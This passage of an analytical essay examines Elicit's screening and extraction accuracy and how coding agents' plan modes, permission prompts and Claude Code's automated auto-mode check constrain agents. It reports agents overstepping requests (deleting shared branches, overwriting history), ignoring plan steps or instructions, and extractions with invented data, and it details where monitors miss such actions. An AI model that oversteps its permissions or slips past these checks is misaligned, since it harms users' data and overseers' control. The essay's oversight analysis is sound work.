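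Elicit acknowledges part of the problem in *Elicit Systematic Review: Now Built for PRISMA 2020* (2026), which says that semantic search is less transparent and reproducible than keyword search and recommends using both. Elicit added keyword search in October 2025, after Lau and Golder's test. Before that, it advised users who needed a review of publishable quality to run their keyword searches elsewhere and import the papers.

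### Errors that the table can show

Users can see a screening mistake if they open the right row. Across Lau and Golder's four reviews, Elicit included 191 papers, but only 81 were eligible. The rest included plans for studies that had not yet reported results. Some exclusions were hard to defend. Elicit excluded one paper on breast reconstruction that met every criterion and scored 4.8, but included others with the same score. Another paper appeared twice, and Elicit included one copy and excluded the other.

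Mistakes can also begin with the criteria. Some of the criteria Elicit suggested to Lau and Golder did not match those in the original reviews, so they adjusted them before screening. This is a good argument for letting users edit criteria, since rewording one can correct dozens of decisions. In *How we evaluated Elicit Systematic Review* (2025), Elicit compared its screening with published reviews and reported that it correctly kept 94 per cent of papers. In the newer test by Tang and colleagues, abstract screening kept 96.9 per cent of the eligible papers and rejected 92.5 per cent of the others. Full-text screening kept 99.5 per cent of the eligible papers but rejected only 70.1 per cent of the others, so users still have to remove a fair number of unsuitable papers.

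The independent tests of data extraction agree fairly well on what Elicit finds easy and difficult:

- Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, compared Elicit with human reviewers on 30 articles and three items per article. Elicit scored 100 per cent for study design and for the description of participants, but 77 per cent for the item specific to each review, such as its main outcome. Four of the 90 extractions contained invented or wrongly labelled data.
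- Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, used 20 randomised trials and seven items. They judged only 4.3 per cent of the extractions wrong, but 45.7 per cent lacked something important. For the effects of the treatment, 19 of 20 were incomplete.
- Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the AI Tool "Elicit" as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer*, checked 602 data points from 43 studies. Elicit was right in 81.4 per cent of cases and the human reviewers in 86.7 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

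The first two teams ran Elicit in the summer of 2024, before it could read figures. In a fourth evaluation, *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, Meliante, Coco and colleagues (2025) found that only 51.4 per cent of extractions were accurate. They ran their searches in February 2023, so this result is weak evidence about the product today.

Tang and colleagues report 95.6 per cent accuracy for the current version. Their test covered methods, participants and treatments but not results, which were the weak point in 2024 and matter most for the conclusion. In the desk example, a wrong entry under "less pain" would change the tally, while a wrong participant count might do no harm.

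Incomplete cells are harder to catch than wrong ones. Suppose a trial measured pain at three months and one year and found an improvement only at three months. If the cell gives only the three-month result, the quotation beside it will match word for word. A user who checks the quotation will approve the cell and learn about the one-year result only by opening the paper.

### How long checking takes

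Suppose a review starts with 1,000 papers, 50 of them eligible. At the error rates from Tang and colleagues, abstract screening would keep roughly 48 of the 50 and wrongly keep about 71 of the other 950. A user can easily find the 71 by reading the 119 included papers, but the two lost papers are among the 881 excluded ones. Checking a random sample of 100 exclusions would give the user about a one in five chance of seeing at least one of them.

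Full-text screening would then remove about 50 of the 71 unsuitable papers, leaving 69 papers in total. With 15 columns, the table would have 1,035 cells. About 46 would be wrong at the accuracy Tang and colleagues report, and about 190 at the accuracy Hilkenmeier and colleagues found.

If checking takes half a minute for each abstract, five minutes for each full-text decision and one minute for each cell, the whole review would take about 35 hours to check, with roughly half of that spent on the cells. A research team that would otherwise need months can spare that time, and some teams do at least part of the checking. For *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services* (2026), a review of services for people who inject drugs, one of three reviewers checked everything that Elicit had extracted. Someone who wants an answer by the afternoon will not check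 that much. At Elicit's upper limit of 40,000 papers, checking the abstracts alone would take more than 330 hours.

In practice, people check what the tool selects. For a 2026 review, *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, Elicit ranked 5,000 records and passed 20 on to full-text screening. A human reviewer checked all 20. Elicit had no access to the full text of ten of them, and the reviewer found three of those ten useful as related evidence. This check could not show whether any of the other 4,980 records were relevant.

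It is also unclear how well ordinary users would do this checking. The evaluators had the experts' answers to compare with, and none of these studies measured how many errors people notice when they have only Elicit's table and quotations. A supporting quotation probably makes checking faster, but it also directs the user to the passage that the model chose.

Helms Andersen et al. and Hilkenmeier et al. recommend instead that a person extract the data independently and then check the cells where they and Elicit disagree. In Hilkenmeier et al.'s test, whenever the two agreed, the answer was correct. The correct answers were decided by consensus, so a mistake shared by the person and the tool might have gone unnoticed, but the result is still encouraging. This method takes more work than clicking through quotations, but it keeps Elicit from influencing the reviewer's first judgement.

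In Elicit's dual review, available on its most expensive plan, two people decide on each paper without seeing each other's choices, and Elicit then lists their disagreements. But their decisions aren't fully independent, because both see Elicit's recommendation first. If it leads them to make the same mistake, the paper won't appear on the list.

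## Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Jules: coding agents that write a plan first

A coding agent reads and changes a program's source code, then runs commands to build and test the result. Its plan is text for a model to read, like Gemini's research plan, whereas Elicit's software takes many of a user's corrections as data for the next step. A bad coding plan can lead to deleted data or a broken program, which is worse than the few minutes usually wasted by a bad research plan.

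### From request to changed files

Most of these products follow the same sequence. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the user presses Shift+Tab to switch to plan mode, where the agent may read and propose but is not supposed to change anything yet. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent asks clarifying questions, searches the code for relevant files and writes a plan. The user can edit the plan through chat or directly in the file, and then clicks to build it. Smith (2025), in *Introducing Plan Mode*, describes the plan as a Markdown file (plain text with simple formatting marks). It lists file paths and to-dos, and the user can add or remove individual to-dos.

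Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI offer a similar plan mode in a terminal, a window for typed commands. Jules, another Google coding agent, works on a copy of the code on Google's servers, and the user can leave while it runs.

Suppose the developer of an online shop asks an agent to let customers delete their accounts. The agent reads the code, asks whether customers should confirm by email, and proposes four steps:

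1. Add a button to the settings page.
2. Delete the customer's record.
3. Delete the customer's orders.
4. Write tests.

The developer knows the accountants need old orders and so replaces step 3 with "keep the orders but remove the name and address". Spotting this mistake takes knowledge of the business more than programming skill, and correcting it in the plan takes one line. Once the agent has written the code, the developer would have to find the same mistake among changes to perhaps a dozen files.

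GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, announced an early product of this kind, Copilot Workspace, on 29 April 2024 (Visual Studio Magazine, *Natural Language Coding Advances with Technical Preview of GitHub Copilot Workspace*, 2024). GitHub said it went from task to specification to plan to code, and users could edit both the specification and the plan. For the shop, the specification would state that orders remain when an account disappears, and the plan would describe the changes to each file. By the end of 2024, GitHub (2024) had opened the preview to all paying Copilot customers.

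GitHub ended Copilot Workspace on 30 May 2025. In *Copilot Workspace Sunset* (2025), GitHub Next, the company's research group, said that its purpose was to turn research previews into products and that newer products already used the techniques it had developed. It pointed users to the agent modes in VS Code and to Copilot Coding Agent, but admitted that these were not "a 1:1 match". It didn't mention low use or faults in the plans. Several users replied that they would miss the control. One had enjoyed the planning but had never got decent edits from the tool.

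### What stops the agent from editing early

In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the developer Armin Ronacher (2025) examined how Claude Code kept its agent from changing files while it planned. He found that the plan was an ordinary Markdown file in its own folder. Claude Code repeatedly instructed the model not to edit any other file, but the tools for writing files were still available, and the agent seemed to use the normal editing tool on its plan. Ronacher had expected the tools to become read-only, but as far as he could tell, only the prompt restricted edits.

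Anthropic now documents a firmer limit, which is enforced. Edits "stay blocked until you approve the plan", except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made bypass mode available, a setting that turns off nearly all permission checks. Anthropic may have added the block after Ronacher wrote. But he also mentions that he habitually gave Claude Code all permissions, so he may have been describing sessions in which the block doesn't apply.

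A block on edits doesn't cover everything, because an agent can also change files with shell commands, the typed instructions that an operating system carries out. Planning often requires such commands, for instance to search the code or list recent changes. Claude Code handles them in one of three ways:

- If bypass mode is available in a terminal session, nearly all commands run without any check, so the limit is only an instructed one.
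- If auto mode is available, a second model reviews the commands and blocks those it judges unsafe, unless the user has switched this off for planning. The agent can't skip this automated check, but the second model can misjudge a command.
- In the remaining sessions, any command outside a built-in list of read-only ones triggers a permission prompt.

Two developers who both see "plan mode on" at the bottom of the screen may therefore have quite different protection.

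Google describes a simpler arrangement for Gemini CLI, in which plan mode restricts the agent to a subset of its tools (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). The agent can read and search files but can't modify any except its own plans. If the software does withhold the other tools, the limit is enforced.

This limit could loosen in two ways. Users can adapt plan mode with their own policies, and the agent can use read-only tools from outside services, for example to inspect a database's structure. In the second case, Gemini CLI relies on correct information about which outside tools are read-only.

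Cursor's page on plan mode doesn't explain what prevents edits during planning. Jules copies the user's code to a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Google's cloud, according to *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (Korevec, 2025). The original code stays the same during and after planning, until someone accepts the changes. This protects the code more than a plan mode does, because a plan mode stops restricting the agent once the user approves the plan.

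In Claude Code, users approve the plan and choose how closely to supervise the work from the same menu. One option approves the plan and continues in auto mode, another approves it and asks the user about each edit, and a third keeps the agent planning. In a session with bypass permissions enabled, the first option instead turns off prompts for the rest of the session. A developer might read all four steps of the account-deletion plan carefully and then choose auto mode out of habit, which would also approve any other step that the second model lets through.

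In Claude Code, users can also approve a plan by accident. Shift+Tab normally exits plan mode, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan. A user who wants to leave without approving has to press Esc first.

### What an edit to the plan changes

A Claude Code user can press Ctrl+G to open the proposed plan in a text editor and change it. Ronacher found that the agent reads the plan file from disk when it leaves plan mode, so it starts work from the edited version. Editing the file leaves the other lines as they were, unlike requesting a change in the chat. But neither Ronacher nor Anthropic describes a program that compares the agent's later changes with the plan.

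In the shop, the agent reads the new step 3 and writes code that strips names and addresses from old orders. Suppose the database has a rule that deletes a customer's orders whenever the customer's record is deleted. When a customer closes an account, step 2 deletes the record, and the orders are deleted with it. The agent has followed the edited plan exactly, but the edit has failed because neither the developer nor the model took the rule into account. The developer would do well to ask in step 4 for a test that deletes a customer and then looks for the orders, which would reveal the problem.

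A prohibition a developer adds to a plan, such as "do not touch the payments folder", is an instructed limit, so it does not guarantee that Claude Code will comply. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which Claude Code's software applies in every mode. In auto mode, the second model also blocks actions that go against a boundary the user has stated in the conversation, but that boundary can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A boundary typed only into the plan may not reach the second model, because Anthropic's list of what that model receives includes the user's messages but does not mention a plan edited by hand.

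Some settings make the wording of the plan matter more. Claude Code can offer to clear the planning conversation when the user approves the plan. The agent then presumably loses anything the developer explained only in chat, such as why the accountants need the orders. Gemini CLI uses Google's stronger Pro models for planning, and a different model may then write the code. In both cases, a sentence of explanation is worth adding to the plan.

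Plans can also be useful after the code is written. When the result is wrong, Cursor advises users to revert the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again, which it says is often faster than fixing the code with more messages. By then the developer knows what the first plan left out, such as the deletion rule, and can add it. Reverting works well for code because developers normally keep earlier versions, but it won't restore orders that the agent has deleted from a live database.

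### How closely agents follow a plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research coding agent, on real bug reports from software projects. They tested it with four language models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch with tests. In seven other settings, the researchers removed the plan; dropped, added or moved a step; or repeated the plan every five actions.

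They scored each run on three measures between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share of planned steps that occur at all. Order is the share that occur in the right sequence, counting the first time each one appears. Fidelity falls when the agent takes kinds of steps that the plan doesn't include. The overall score is their geometric mean:

overall score = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result has taken two of the four steps, in the right order, and nothing else. It scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives a fairly respectable 0.63 overall even though it skipped half the plan.

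Adding a fifth step, a summary of the changes, barely affected three models' overall scores. With that plan, Devstral-small scored 0.92 on the bugs it fixed, DeepSeek-V3 0.81 and GPT-5 mini 0.76. Every model except Devstral-small tended to skip the test that reproduces the bug. GPT-5 mini often skipped it on easier bugs and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored much lower, but in some settings it produced malformed tool calls in hundreds of runs, so its scores partly reflect those errors.

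Some of the settings resemble edits a user might make. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction step from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still carried it out in some runs, though less consistently than when they had no plan. A plan that leaves out a step doesn't forbid it, so a user who wants to prevent a step would do better to say so in the plan than to just delete the line.

Changing the order had a limited effect too. When Liu and colleagues moved the reproduction test to after the patch, Devstral-small still performed nearly every step but often wrote the test first. On the bugs it fixed, its coverage was 0.99 and its order score was 0.75.

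Repeating the plan every five actions raised the success rate of all four models and made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely. Liu and colleagues suspect that the plan loses influence as error messages and file contents build up in the text the model reads. On a harder set of bugs, overall scores fell by 13 per cent on average, but that comparison included only 31 bugs.

These results show that models leave out and reorder the steps of an explicit plan, but not how often Claude Code or Cursor ignores a user's correction. SWE-agent's plan was a general procedure in its standing instructions, and no user had read or approved it. The measures also count kinds of steps, so an agent that deleted the shop's orders after the developer told it to keep them could still score 1. Today's products run on newer and mostly stronger models.

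*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examines more specific instructions, which developers write in files such as AGENTS.md and agents load at the start of each session. The study covered 6,541 commits (saved sets of code changes) that agents had made in 268 projects. The researchers turned individual instructions into scripts that check whether a commit complies.

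Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. Compliance varied by kind of instruction and by agent, so a developer who sees an agent obey three instructions can't assume it will obey a fourth. The commits come from real projects, which makes the test closer to everyday use than a benchmark. But a script can only check instructions whose effects show up in the files, and a standing rule may not influence a model as much as a plan the user just approved. Voria and colleagues suggest that some agents may need enforcement beyond the instruction file.

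### When the agent should depart from the plan

An agent that always followed its plan would not be ideal either, because it writes the plan before it has tried anything. When Liu and colleagues tested models without the standard plan, each fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had not fixed with the plan. Allowing for chance variation between runs reduced this to 4 to 16 bugs per model.

When Liu and colleagues inspected these cases, they found that the plan had led the models to write faulty reproduction tests and then keep changing the patch to pass them. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers warn that the models may have memorized some of these fixes from their training data.

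Overall, though, all four models fixed more bugs with the plan than without it. An incomplete plan was worse than none. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out the validation step. A user who deletes "run the tests" to save time may therefore get worse code than one who left the plan unchanged. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers of agents should monitor compliance but not try to maximise it.

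The shop example shows why. Suppose the agent notices the deletion rule when it reaches step 2. If it follows the plan as written, customers' orders will disappear. It could change the rule first, which the plan doesn't mention, or stop and ask the developer. Either would serve the purpose of the edit, which was to keep the orders. But if the agent goes back to deleting them because keeping them proves complicated, it overrides the developer's decision.

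The two departures differ in whether the agent still responds to the user's reasons, even though they might look equally large in a log. Responding to those reasons is the tracking condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set for meaningful control. The model may have no information about those reasons, which is another argument for writing them into the plan. The agent should also report any departure so that the developer can judge it.

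### Plans that approve themselves

Jules doesn't wait indefinitely for approval. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* tells users to click "approve plan" when they are ready, but says that if they navigate away, Jules will "eventually auto-approve the plan" on a timer, so they don't need to watch it. Google doesn't state how long the timer runs. Korevec promises that users can modify the plan before, during and after execution, but users who have left can do so only when they return, and Jules may have already written the code by then.

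For auto-approved plans, a second agent called the Planning Critic reviews and refines the plan before Jules runs any code, according to Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (26 January 2026). Google reports a 9.5 per cent reduction in task failure rates but gives no method or starting rate. If 20 in 100 tasks had failed before, about 18 would fail now.

Google doesn't define a failure either. If it counts only unfinished tasks as failures, then code that deletes the shop's orders without an error message would count as a success. The critic can take over some of the technical review, and could well catch a plan that names a nonexistent file or leaves out the tests. But users still have to supply their intentions, because the critic can't detect that the accountants need the orders unless that is written in the request or the code.

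Devin, Cognition's coding agent, has used both a timer and the model's own judgement. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback by default and then proceeds. Users can change this in the settings, or click "Wait for my approval" for a complex task. The thirty-second wait may no longer exist. The page describing it was up in July 2026, but by November its address led to a general introduction. In that month's release notes, Cognition (2026) listed Plan as a mode of Ask, a part of Devin separate from its agent modes.

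Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) describes another approach, in which Devin rates its confidence as green, yellow or red, waits for approval when it is unsure of its plan, and otherwise goes ahead. Cognition reported that green ratings were twice as likely as red ones to lead to a change that developers merged into their code. This is useful to know, but Devin could still make many mistakes when it is confident. If developers merged 30 per cent of the changes rated red, for example, they would have merged 60 per cent of the green ones and rejected or abandoned the other 40 per cent.

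Cognition planned to drop the setting that controls whether Devin proceeds automatically, and told users they could ask Devin to wait instead. Pausing would then probably depend on Devin following that instruction rather than on a setting that enforces it.

Google's Antigravity, a coding environment built around agents, lets users choose how the agent handles plan reviews. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings* lists three policies. With "Request Review", the agent tells the user that a plan is ready, then stops. With "Always Proceed", it continues immediately, even if it has just asked for a review. With "Agent Decides", the model chooses when to wait.

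Even the strictest policy seems to depend on the model, because the agent stops only after it has produced a plan and asked for a review. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Is "Plan Mode" removed from the IDE?*, one user complained that the plan mode button had gone and that asking the agent to plan first didn't always work. Another wanted to stop the agent from planning because they had already supplied their own plan. These complaints are too few to show how common either problem is.

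Antigravity users can also comment on a plan while the agent works. Google says the agent takes in the comments "without stopping its execution flow", so a comment on step 2 may arrive after step 2 is done. Replit (2026) likewise lists a setting that approves plans automatically.

There is a good case for timers. If Jules had to wait for approval of every plan, a developer who gave it five tasks in the evening would find five plans and no code in the morning. Since Jules works on a copy, a bad plan mostly wastes computing time. Many teams review every change before they merge it into the real program, so they can still reject the result. Developers may also pay more attention to the plans that matter if they don't have to approve one for every spelling correction.

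The argument against relying on a review of the finished code is that it is a poor substitute for reading the plan. In the original plan for the shop, the mistake was one short line, "delete the customer's orders". In the finished code, it might be a tidy function with a passing test that confirms the orders are gone, so a reviewer looking for bugs would find none.

Thirty seconds is also little time to review a plan. A user who reads 240 words a minute can read 120 words before Devin proceeds, and its plans often include code snippets and links to check. A separate copy of the code doesn't prevent every kind of damage either, because an agent that has the password for the live database or can send emails can do harm before anyone reviews a merge.

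Letting a timer approve the plan is reasonable when the agent works on a separate copy and can't reach live systems, and a person who knows the purpose of the task will review the result. That reviewer should know whether a person or a timer approved the plan. But the timer gives an absent user no control over the plan, so the protection comes from the separate copy and the later review.

xAI's coding agent requires developers to review the plan even in auto mode and always-approve mode. After that, it can run commands without asking further questions. If a developer leaves before the plan is ready, no code will be waiting when they come back, a delay that Google's timer avoids.

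## Claude Code's permission prompts and their replacement by an automated check

A plan covers a whole task, while a permission prompt covers one tool call. Claude Code used to show these prompts by default. Since August 2026, it has started more and more sessions in auto mode, where an automated check by a second model replaces most prompts. Anthropic defended the change with data on how badly people review commands. The data are detailed, but Anthropic sells the product, and some of the data prove less than they seem to.

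### From a prompt for every command to a default check

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the automated check in March 2026, Claude Code used to ask by default before every file change and shell command, so a developer couldn't start a large task and walk away.

Users could reduce the number of prompts by writing an allow rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt, by clicking "don't ask again" in the dialog, or by starting in bypass mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 62 per cent had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

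Many of the allow rules were very broad. A developer tired of approving test scripts might allow every command that starts with "python". But Python is a general programming language, so a one-line Python command can delete a folder as easily as a shell command can. Anthropic reports that 43 per cent of users had rules of this kind and another 5 per cent allowed any shell command, but it doesn't make clear whether this means all users or only those who wrote rules.

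Auto mode began as a research preview for Team plan customers, who had to switch it on. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on those plans.

By late November, Anthropic documented auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide, had confirmed this on 12 November. Scripted sessions still begin with manual approval, as do those of organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Anyone can return to prompts by pressing Shift+Tab. Shell command prompts now include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a user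 who goes back to reviewing commands may be offered auto mode again at each one.

### How the check decides

In auto mode, Claude Code puts each tool call through three steps:

1. It applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a narrow allow rule normally lets the call through. Broad rules, like the one for Python, don't count in auto mode, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip the check.
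2. It lets through actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the check, mainly shell commands and network requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. The checking model first decides quickly whether to allow a tool call, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it flags the call, it reviews the same material again and reasons at length before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless calls, while the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent of them.

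The check receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the check to a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, which may contain text meant to manipulate a model. Because of these omissions, if the agent cancels a job called abc123, for example, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

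In one of Anthropic's examples, a user made a vague request to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. To clear such a block, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous.

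When the check blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code shows permission prompts again. Users can't change these thresholds. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes, so manual approval may last for only one prompt.

Claude Code treats a few deletions separately, such as a command to remove the user's whole home folder. In a terminal, it asks the user first and refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. This timer protects an absent user, unlike the one in Jules, because the worst result is an unfinished task. Claude Code also refuses a call if the automated check fails to return a verdict.

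Software therefore enforces a pause before a command, and a model then decides whether the command runs. How much protection this gives depends on how often the model is right and how well the user would have judged the same commands.

### What Anthropic measured

For its main study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

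The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the automated check blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

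Users click to approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent reported in Anthropic's earlier post on how it built auto mode. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents.

### What the approval and rejection rates show

Anthropic infers from the 97 per cent approval rate that many users click through prompts reflexively. That may be true, but the approval rate isn't enough to show it, because careful users would also approve most commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of commands, almost the same as the 100 per cent approved by someone who never reads a prompt.

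In the same example, users who approve 97 per cent of commands refuse 30 in 1,000, and at least 29 of those 30 are harmless. Most refusals would therefore have little to do with danger. A developer may refuse a safe command because it is slow or because the agent has misunderstood the task.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such decisions. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A product that offers to stop asking after the tenth approval may turn approvals given out of fatigue into a standing rule.

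The 39 per cent rejection rate is just as hard to interpret. A Claude Code user who wants a different plan chooses "No, keep planning" and types what to change. A request for an extra test or a different software library presumably counts as a rejection, even if the plan contained no error. If users revise each plan until they accept it, this rate means about two requests for changes for every three accepted plans. People may also turn on plan mode because they want to discuss the approach.

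Still, changing a plan to suit a preference is a form of control, even when it doesn't correct a mistake. Users get one plan per task, written mostly in ordinary language, and they know what the task is for. A permission prompt appears mid-task and shows a command whose purpose they may have to guess. These differences plausibly explain why people engage more with the plan. Google's team saw much less engagement with research plans, where mistakes matter less and users know less about the subject.

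### Why the testers missed so many commands

The study of 1,053 testers is much better evidence than the click counts because it included planted commands that everyone should have refused. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83 per cent of these dangerous commands, which suggests that approval fatigue (the loss of attention from answering many similar prompts) is not the only problem. Showing fewer prompts would probably help, but by these figures testers would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

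The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read each one, so the late group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised the command's position.

The setting may also have lowered detection, because the testers weren't working on their own projects. They had nothing to lose and knew little about the files. A developer who sees a command to delete a folder called "customer-backups" may remember that the folder holds the only copy. But testers who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than a developer with a deadline.

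With one command per tester, the study can't show how detection varied between people. Everyone might catch roughly one dangerous command in seven, or one person in seven might read every prompt and catch nearly all the dangerous commands while the others catch almost none. In the second case, auto mode would help most users but could be worse for the careful ones. Anthropic's engineers concede that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

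The prompts themselves are probably part of the explanation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of production systems, found that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Inadequate user review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). One uninformative prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

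An independent experiment suggests that people supervise an agent better when the prompt describes the consequence of each action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass for $25. One group of 34 had to approve or block every action, using prompts that described in plain language what would happen, including any recipient or amount. They blocked about 60 per cent of the actions that the user hadn't requested.

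This is far above 13.6 per cent, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, many of them for unwanted actions. Deciding whether to buy a lounge pass is also easier than working out what a shell command does. And some participants may have welcomed the extra help, since 88 per cent allowed a call to the airport that nobody had asked for. Even under these conditions, people approved 40 per cent of the actions that exceeded the request. But they still reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is poor evidence of actual control.

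### Would a person improve on the check?

Using both human approval and the automated check might stop more commands than the check alone. Anthropic's figures suggest a gain of 6 commands, the number that testers stopped but the check allowed. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers stopped 143 in total, so both stopped 137 (143 − 6). That leaves 110 of the 1,053 commands that neither stopped (1,053 − 800 − 6 − 137).

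| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check stopped 943 commands. Adding human review to the check would therefore have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but it would also have brought back every prompt that auto mode removes.

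The testers stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked (14.6 per cent), but only 6 of the 116 that it wrongly allowed (5.2 per cent). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Six is a small number, but the gap suggests that some commands are hard for both people and models to judge.

A better reviewer, one who stopped half of the 116, would raise detection to 94.5 per cent. But that person would have to review nearly every command, because the check classifies nearly all of them as safe. Asking a person only about the doubtful cases can't catch any of the 116, because the check let them through as safe.

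Referring doubtful cases to a person can reduce protection. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model reviewed each action and passed the ones it flagged to the participant. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, and participants then approved 46 per cent of them. This is a reason for caution about Claude Code's return to manual approval, because the user has to judge an action that the check has just blocked and may not have followed the last hour of work.

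The check's 89 per cent comes from planted commands that were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes tend to look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, the check missed 17 per cent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic has since replaced the model behind the check and given it more information, so this miss rate may be out of date.

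In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Yan cites similar evidence from a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. Users can help prevent such misses by making precise requests, which leave the check less to infer.

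A detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would detect 100 per cent of dangerous calls. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the August study. The earlier figure of 0.4 per cent is low, but if dangerous calls are rare, most blocks could still be false alarms. With 10 dangerous calls in 10,000, the check would block about 9 of them along with 40 harmless ones. A false alarm normally leads only to a retry, which the user may never notice. For the same reason, a count of blocks proves no more than a count of approvals. Anthropic cites blocks in about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a software company, as evidence that the check is "doing real work", but the count would be the same if most of those blocks were mistakes.

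### What the flagged sessions can show

The comparison of 6.3 with 2.4 per cent is based on real work and real harm, which the study with testers couldn't use. But both figures are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged.

An invented example shows why this matters. Out of 100,000 manual sessions, the systems flag 1,000, and 63 of those (6.3 per cent) contain serious harm. Out of 100,000 auto mode sessions, they flag 3,000, perhaps because the agent runs longer and does more in each session, and 72 of those (2.4 per cent) contain serious harm. Serious harm would then be more common in auto mode, even though the percentage for flagged sessions is less than half as high. It is just as possible that the systems flag a smaller share of auto mode sessions than of manual ones, in which case the published figures would understate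 the benefit of auto mode.

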